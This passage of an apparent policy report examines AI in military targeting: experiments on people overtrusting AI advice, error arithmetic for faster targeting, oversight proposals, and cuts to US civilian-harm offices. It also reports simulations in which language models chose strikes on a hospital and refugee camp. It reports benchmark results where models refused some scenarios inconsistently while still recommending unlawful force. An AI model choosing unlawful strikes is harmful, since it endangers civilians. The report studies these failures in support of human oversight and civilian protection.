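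Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. A little knowledge of AI seemed to make them trust it more. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 19 percent for people who had heard least about AI. It peaked at 29 percent for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent for the most familiar. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

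Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot's random advice. In each round of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for less than a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot gave its opinion, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

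In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants did so 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

These numbers are alarming, but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was unlike military target identification. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They had unlimited time to decide but could not look at the symbol again, whereas a military reviewer can normally ask for another image. The experiment most closely resembles a review in which the reviewer has only one database record as evidence.

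### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the answer, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

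The paper also reports that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44 percent of the analysed trials for cadets and 45 percent for civilians. These figures probably overstate the problem. The paper describes the analysed trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 of them for the cadets, close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 test conditions ≈ 524). The 44 percent therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the cadet kept it.

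By a rough estimate, cadets ignored about half of the AI's useful corrections. This assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and that cadets' first answers were wrong 23 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds. Cadets would then have needed to change their answer in about 59 of the 258 trials where the AI was right, but they changed it in about 29.

One experiment came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a military decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when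 the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre simulated decisions to use lethal force and concluded that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

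The Israeli result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they catch the computer's mistakes, because the reported comparison is between two sources of advice, not between right and wrong advice. A fuller explanation that leads officers to approve more of the software's proposals is an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct. The participants also had no superior demanding more targets, whereas some Israeli officers say they had one in Gaza.

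Orders can produce the same behaviour as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers. They think early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Some of +972 Magazine's sources described orders to trust the software, and an experiment on individual psychology cannot test the effect of such orders.

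### Whether time, training or stated confidence helped

There is little evidence on time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched three to four percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds both gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had minutes with reviewers who had hours.

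Training looks more promising, though the cadet study cannot prove that it works. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways. Practice may also help. In the larger survey, people with a perfect practice score switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice answer wrong.

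The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. The better description raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points in the nine-country survey, but the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read it. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment it was not, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were also the group that a false assurance could mislead most. These studies did not test confidence scores for individual targets, which differ from a general description of a system.

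Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

### How many errors pass when the number of targets rises tenfold

Even a careful reviewer has limited time. Suppose an invented team of ten people each spends eight hours a day checking targets, which gives them 4,800 minutes in total. Suppose also that 5 percent of the proposed targets are wrong. Then:

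**Wrong targets approved = targets × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors the team catches)**

| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Wrong targets proposed | Approved if the team catches 90% | Approved if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

If the team still catches 90 percent of errors at 400 targets a day, which is within the range of the American campaign in Iran, it goes from approving one wrong target every five days to approving two a day. If the shorter review also cuts its detection rate to 50 percent, it approves ten a day, 50 times as many as before. The size of that drop is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it. To keep to one wrong target every five days at 400 targets a day, the team would have to catch 99 percent of errors.

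A second check helps only if it is independent. Suppose two reviewers each catch half the errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter, or five of the 20 wrong targets. If both read the same faulty record, they may miss the same ten. If nothing in the file reveals the errors, reviewers will catch none of them, even with 120 minutes instead of 12.

Better checking would address only some of the harm from a higher tempo. Shereshevsky argues that the law permits but does not require attacks on military objectives, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every lawful target. Once software removes that limit, even a team that caught every error could approve far more destruction than before.

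### Language models choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models do when they choose the targets themselves. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, for a maximum of 252 actions per simulation. The list included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, five strikes on dual-use objects, such as bridges and power facilities, and five strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

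Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian strikes are the clearest failures, because the list openly named the targets and no commander could lawfully choose to bomb a refugee camp. They were also rare, averaging at most about 1.4 percent of all actions for the worst model. A dual-use strike may be lawful, so the dual-use counts measure only how often a model chose actions that would need a careful proportionality assessment.

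Each civilian or dual-use strike also had a fixed casualty value, the average from three real attacks of that type. A bridge counted as five deaths and a hospital as 210. The average value per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the war went on. These values don't reflect the time of day or the number of people present, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths.

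The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were attacks. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

### Later tests of legal compliance

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models in January and February 2026, though newer versions have since overtaken the leading ones too. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. They measured how often the recommendations complied with the law of war where a legal limit applied.

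| Model | Legally compliant recommendations | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Across all the models, 38 percent of violations involved disproportionate force and 27 percent involved attacks on protected sites. Models that recognised the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking a rule. Asking models to reason in writing first raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Compressing the small models to run faster on a laptop made them much worse, and one fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. This drop matters for units that need to run a model without a network connection.

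Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also served as judges, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, individual AI judges agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of three may agree with experts more often, but differences of a few points between the leading models' scores could still come from the judging.

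Refusals were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet region. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier test in which most of the eight models refused over 90 percent of 322 openly unlawful requests. But if a planner mistakes a school for a naval building, the request will not look unlawful, and a model will have no reason to refuse it.

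### Why summarising a file is a different task

In these simulations, the model chooses a course of action and the target description is accurate. Inside a targeting platform, a language model might only summarise intelligence or answer questions about a file, while a person decides on the strike. A model that sometimes picks a hospital from a list might still summarise a report accurately, and one with a perfect legal score could leave out a warning that a record is old.

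The boundary between the two tasks is not firm, because a model that ranks a list of targets influences the choice even if an officer approves each target. Drinkall distinguishes systems that collect and display information from those that suggest courses of action, and places Project Maven in the second group.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show that their tools comply with the law, and that the public should not have to rely on companies' assurances. To test a summarising tool, testers would need to put old dates and conflicting notes into target files and count how often the summary kept them, because a legal quiz would not be enough. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

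The nearest evidence comes from *WARBENCH*, which replaced some of the facts in each scenario with conflicting reports. Replacing 40 percent of the facts lowered the score for the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's military decisions from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. A model that summarized a file this way could confidently describe a building as a barracks when another report in the file described it as a school.

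## Proposals for automated checks and stronger oversight

Armed forces could also use software to find conflicting reports that a reviewer missed, or to detect people who have just walked into range. Most of these proposals need only image comparison or a database search. Armed forces seem to have adopted few of them, and the American offices best placed to request them lost most of their staff in 2025.

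### Four alerts based on past incidents

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, analysed more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. It found 12 ways the harm came about, and thinks AI could at least partly prevent each of them. In most incidents, forces knew too little about the civilians in the area. They overlooked bystanders, mistook civilians for fighters or failed to recognise aid work. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposed four alerts as a starting point.

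One proposal would use image recognition to watch the area around a target and warn the crew when someone else appears, because people concentrating on a target often miss a passer-by. This might have saved Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres from a parked car, if a camera was covering the street and the warning came before the crew released the weapon. It could not have revealed the people inside the building in Mosul. In a busy street, the alert would sound constantly unless the software ignored everyone outside the weapon's hazard radius.

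Another alert would compare the images used for the casualty estimate with new ones taken just before the strike, and flag differences such as extra vehicles beside a building. Shadows and parked cars would cause false alarms. The result also depends on the age of the earlier image. The images that staff reportedly used at Minab probably already showed a school, so comparing them with images from 2026 might have shown no important change. The software would have needed an image from when the building was still part of the base, such as the one from 2013.

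The attack also hit a public health clinic on the Minab base, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images show that a wall went up between the clinic and the base around 2024, and local media reported that the clinic opened in 2025. The same comparison could have detected the new wall, and an alert about it might have led someone to check the whole block again.

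A third tool would warn operators when the vehicle on their screen is no longer the one they had been following, for example because a civilian car took its place at a junction. Dust or a new camera angle could trigger a false alarm by making the same car look different.

The last alert would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross. Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces have run field experiments that showed it was useful. But many military sensors work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see, so the alert would probably not have helped the World Central Kitchen convoy. Fighters can also misuse a symbol, and a protected building may not display one.

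In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces trying to field tools to protect civilians. Palantir's Target Workbench, which has an option to detect people passing through, has since come close to the first alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force uses the program, but it is unclear whether its staff turn the option on. No published test seems to show how many civilians the tool finds or misses, or how often it mistakes something else for a person.

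### Three checks on the target record

CNA's alerts mostly concern what a camera can see shortly before a strike. Other checks would test the database entry and could run months earlier.

Software could search public maps, school registers and business listings for a civilian use at the location of each building coded as military. This might well have caught the error at Minab, where business listings included the school. Staff would need to search downloaded copies, because live searches could reveal which buildings they were planning to attack. A wrong address or a closed school would cause false alarms, and an enemy could add fake schools to a public map. A match should therefore prompt a person to check the building, rather than automatically remove it from the target list.

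Suppose 1,000 target records include ten wrong ones. The software catches nine of them, but also flags 10 percent of the 990 correct records, which is 99. Staff get 108 alerts, and 11 in every 12 are false. The alerts are still useful, because checking 108 buildings for an hour each takes 108 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 1,000 hours. The main danger is the wrong record that the software misses, because staff may assume that the software has cleared it.

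Expiry dates would deal with records that nobody has checked for years. If nobody had confirmed a building's function within a set period, the software would keep the building off the target list until someone did. Most expired records would still be correct, so most checks would change nothing. If each check took an hour, renewing 10,000 records a year would occupy about six full-time analysts.

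Analysts should have to record their evidence of who uses a building now. A date alone would not have been enough at Minab, because staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and each review could have renewed the date. Commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, so the software should block its use until a named officer lifts the block and gives a reason.

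Linking analysts' notes to the database would most directly fix the 2019 failure, in which an analyst recorded the changes at Minab in a separate tool. The software would match each note to a target by identification number or coordinates and show it to anyone who opened that target's entry. It might attach a note with rough coordinates to the wrong building, and a well-studied site could collect hundreds of notes. A language model could pick out the notes that contradict the official entry, but developers would first have to test whether it does so reliably.

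There seem to be no published trials of any of these three checks in targeting. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike may do some of what these checks would do, but the company has not published enough detail to tell.

### The digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations, as the red cross marks their buildings and vehicles, according to ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026). A military hacker who found the emblem on a hospital's server would know that the law protects the server.

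The ICRC began a new phase of its digital emblem project in Geneva on 9 July 2026. So far only a prototype exists, the Authentic Digital Emblem, which ETH Zurich helped to develop. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that engineers still have to test, standardise and validate it. No one has yet decided who would certify that an organisation may use it. In November the ICRC presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

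Burkhalter (2026) explains in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* that the prototype emblem is meant to protect against cyberattacks. Someone planning a missile strike works from a building's coordinates and has no reason to contact its computers, which may be in a data centre in another country. No targeting system is publicly known to read the emblem. The ICRC thinks it could make a difference in the physical world too. A later version might include a certified location that no-strike software could import, but an attacker would still have to load the data and choose to respect it.

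In 2023, CNA described the Human Security Information System, a project led by the US aid agency USAID. The system would let aid groups and others report the locations of clinics, heritage sites and infrastructure in one standard format, which armed forces could import into their systems. It would keep a tamper-resistant log of every entry, so investigators could later see what an organisation had reported and when.

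This could replace the incompatible forms and procedures that aid groups now face in each war. But the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and there is no public sign that the system ever went into use.

### The civilian harm offices and their cuts

Someone has to request these tools, test them and act on their alerts. In the US armed forces, the staff who work on civilian harm are the obvious candidates. In 2019, Congress directed the Pentagon by law to reduce civilian casualties. The Pentagon published its action plan in August 2022 and a department-wide instruction in December 2023, and commands issued their own instructions.

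The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had set up a steering committee, hired specialist staff and established the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handled training and procedures and once had about 30 staff. According to NPR, specialists in the regional commands helped plan strikes and compile no-strike lists, and checked that targets were military. They also suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

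*Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan, March 2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the main policy office and the Center. He had given commanders three choices: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Defense One (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the option that preserved the most. Two others, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, refused all three. According to The Advocate, Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its staff.

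The eventual cuts went deeper than the option most commanders had chosen. Former staff told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that about 90 percent of the programme was gone. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Some accounts put the original team at 16 people instead of ten, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Senators also wrote to Hegseth that he had eliminated the special operations command's entire civilian harm office (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

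The cuts also affected what happened after strikes. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that Southern Command had no way to receive such reports. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center.

The Center still exists in law. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll asked Hegseth to abolish it, but Just Security explains that this would need an act of Congress. The Army instead folded it into other offices in 2025. Wes Bryant, a former staff member, told ProPublica that it "has no mission or mandate or budget".

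Officials have given several reasons. Hegseth says his priority is "lethality" and has complained that "stupid rules of engagement" get in the way of winning. An Army official described the change at the Center as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command told senators the nine people who had left the team still worked on reducing civilian casualties and were "helping us move from compliance to culture." Spreading specialists among other staff could work, since a separate office is easy to ignore. But the specialists would then have other duties, and it would be less clear who must check an old record before a strike. The decision to refill some posts suggests that one person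 was too few.

Some of the programme's costs remained after the cuts. A US official told NPR that commands were now using their own budgets to pay analysts for work the Pentagon had once organised centrally.

### Proposals in Congress and at the UN

In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI, and parts of them went into drafts of the annual defence policy bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describe the main provisions below.

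| Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Records of the data and logic behind target selection, a store of reports on failures and near misses, and training in how to override AI outputs |
| House defence bill | A programme for reporting AI incidents, and a revised weapons policy with rules on auditing |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Audits of high-consequence uses, and extra human review of uncertain outputs |
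| Senator Schiff's bill | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and a named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack |
| Senator Kelly's bill | Records of targeting decisions, and a permanent civilian harm office in the Pentagon |

Records of AI use would provide information that was missing after al-Rawi's death, when Central Command could not say whether AI had helped select that night's target. The Pentagon clearly tracks some uses. In a June 2026 court filing in a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that a version of the company's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Just Security. This total does not prove that the Pentagon has a record for each strike, but it makes keeping one seem less impractical.

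Most of the bills focus on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force. At Minab, a person could have approved the strike, as these bills would require, while relying on a false record. The House text would also cover earlier steps by extending the weapons policy to AI used for planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

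Just Security also notes that the bills do not limit the pace of AI-assisted operations, require a civilian harm assessment before the military fields a system, or provide for reviews after a strike. It mentions no provision for automatic pauses after grave harm or for audits by people outside the Pentagon. Commanders could pause some strikes without shutting down all of Maven. After the first reports from Minab, for instance, they could have suspended only planned strikes on targets with records as old as those used for the Minab strike.

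The Senate text sets narrow limits on offensive use. It would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons and ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Planners could still use AI to nominate targets for ordinary air strikes, and the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

None of this appears to be law yet. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in July to protest the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers often agree on a final text in December or January.

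At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection.

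The UN has moved more slowly, and no agreed UN text seems to require records, outside audits or pauses for decision-support systems. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, but such resolutions do not bind states. Separate, older UN talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty from them might not cover software that only recommends targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) prepared a briefing on military AI in June that drew on its research into Israel's tools in Gaza.

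### Cost, secrecy and lost speed

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate bill would give much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the office has to run more tests with fewer staff, testing could become a formality. A few dozen analysts to check records would be cheap, though, compared with the $2.3 billion requested for Maven and a related system.

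Secrecy is a better reason to limit what is published about strikes than to avoid keeping records of them. Strike logs could reveal intelligence sources if they leaked, and outside auditors would need security clearances. But the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees already handle classified material, so they could examine individual strikes in private and publish totals, such as how many targets the software proposed and how many staff rejected.

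The objection that checks slow down targeting applies mainly to urgent strikes. Software can log its own outputs without taking staff time, and staff can investigate most alerts about planned targets before a war starts.

Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as AI improves. Tying restrictions to measured performance could address this. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow an exception to its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of human operators. In early tests, Maven correctly identified 60 percent of tanks, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, so it would have failed such a standard. Its newer models might pass, but the Pentagon would have to measure their errors and let someone check the results.
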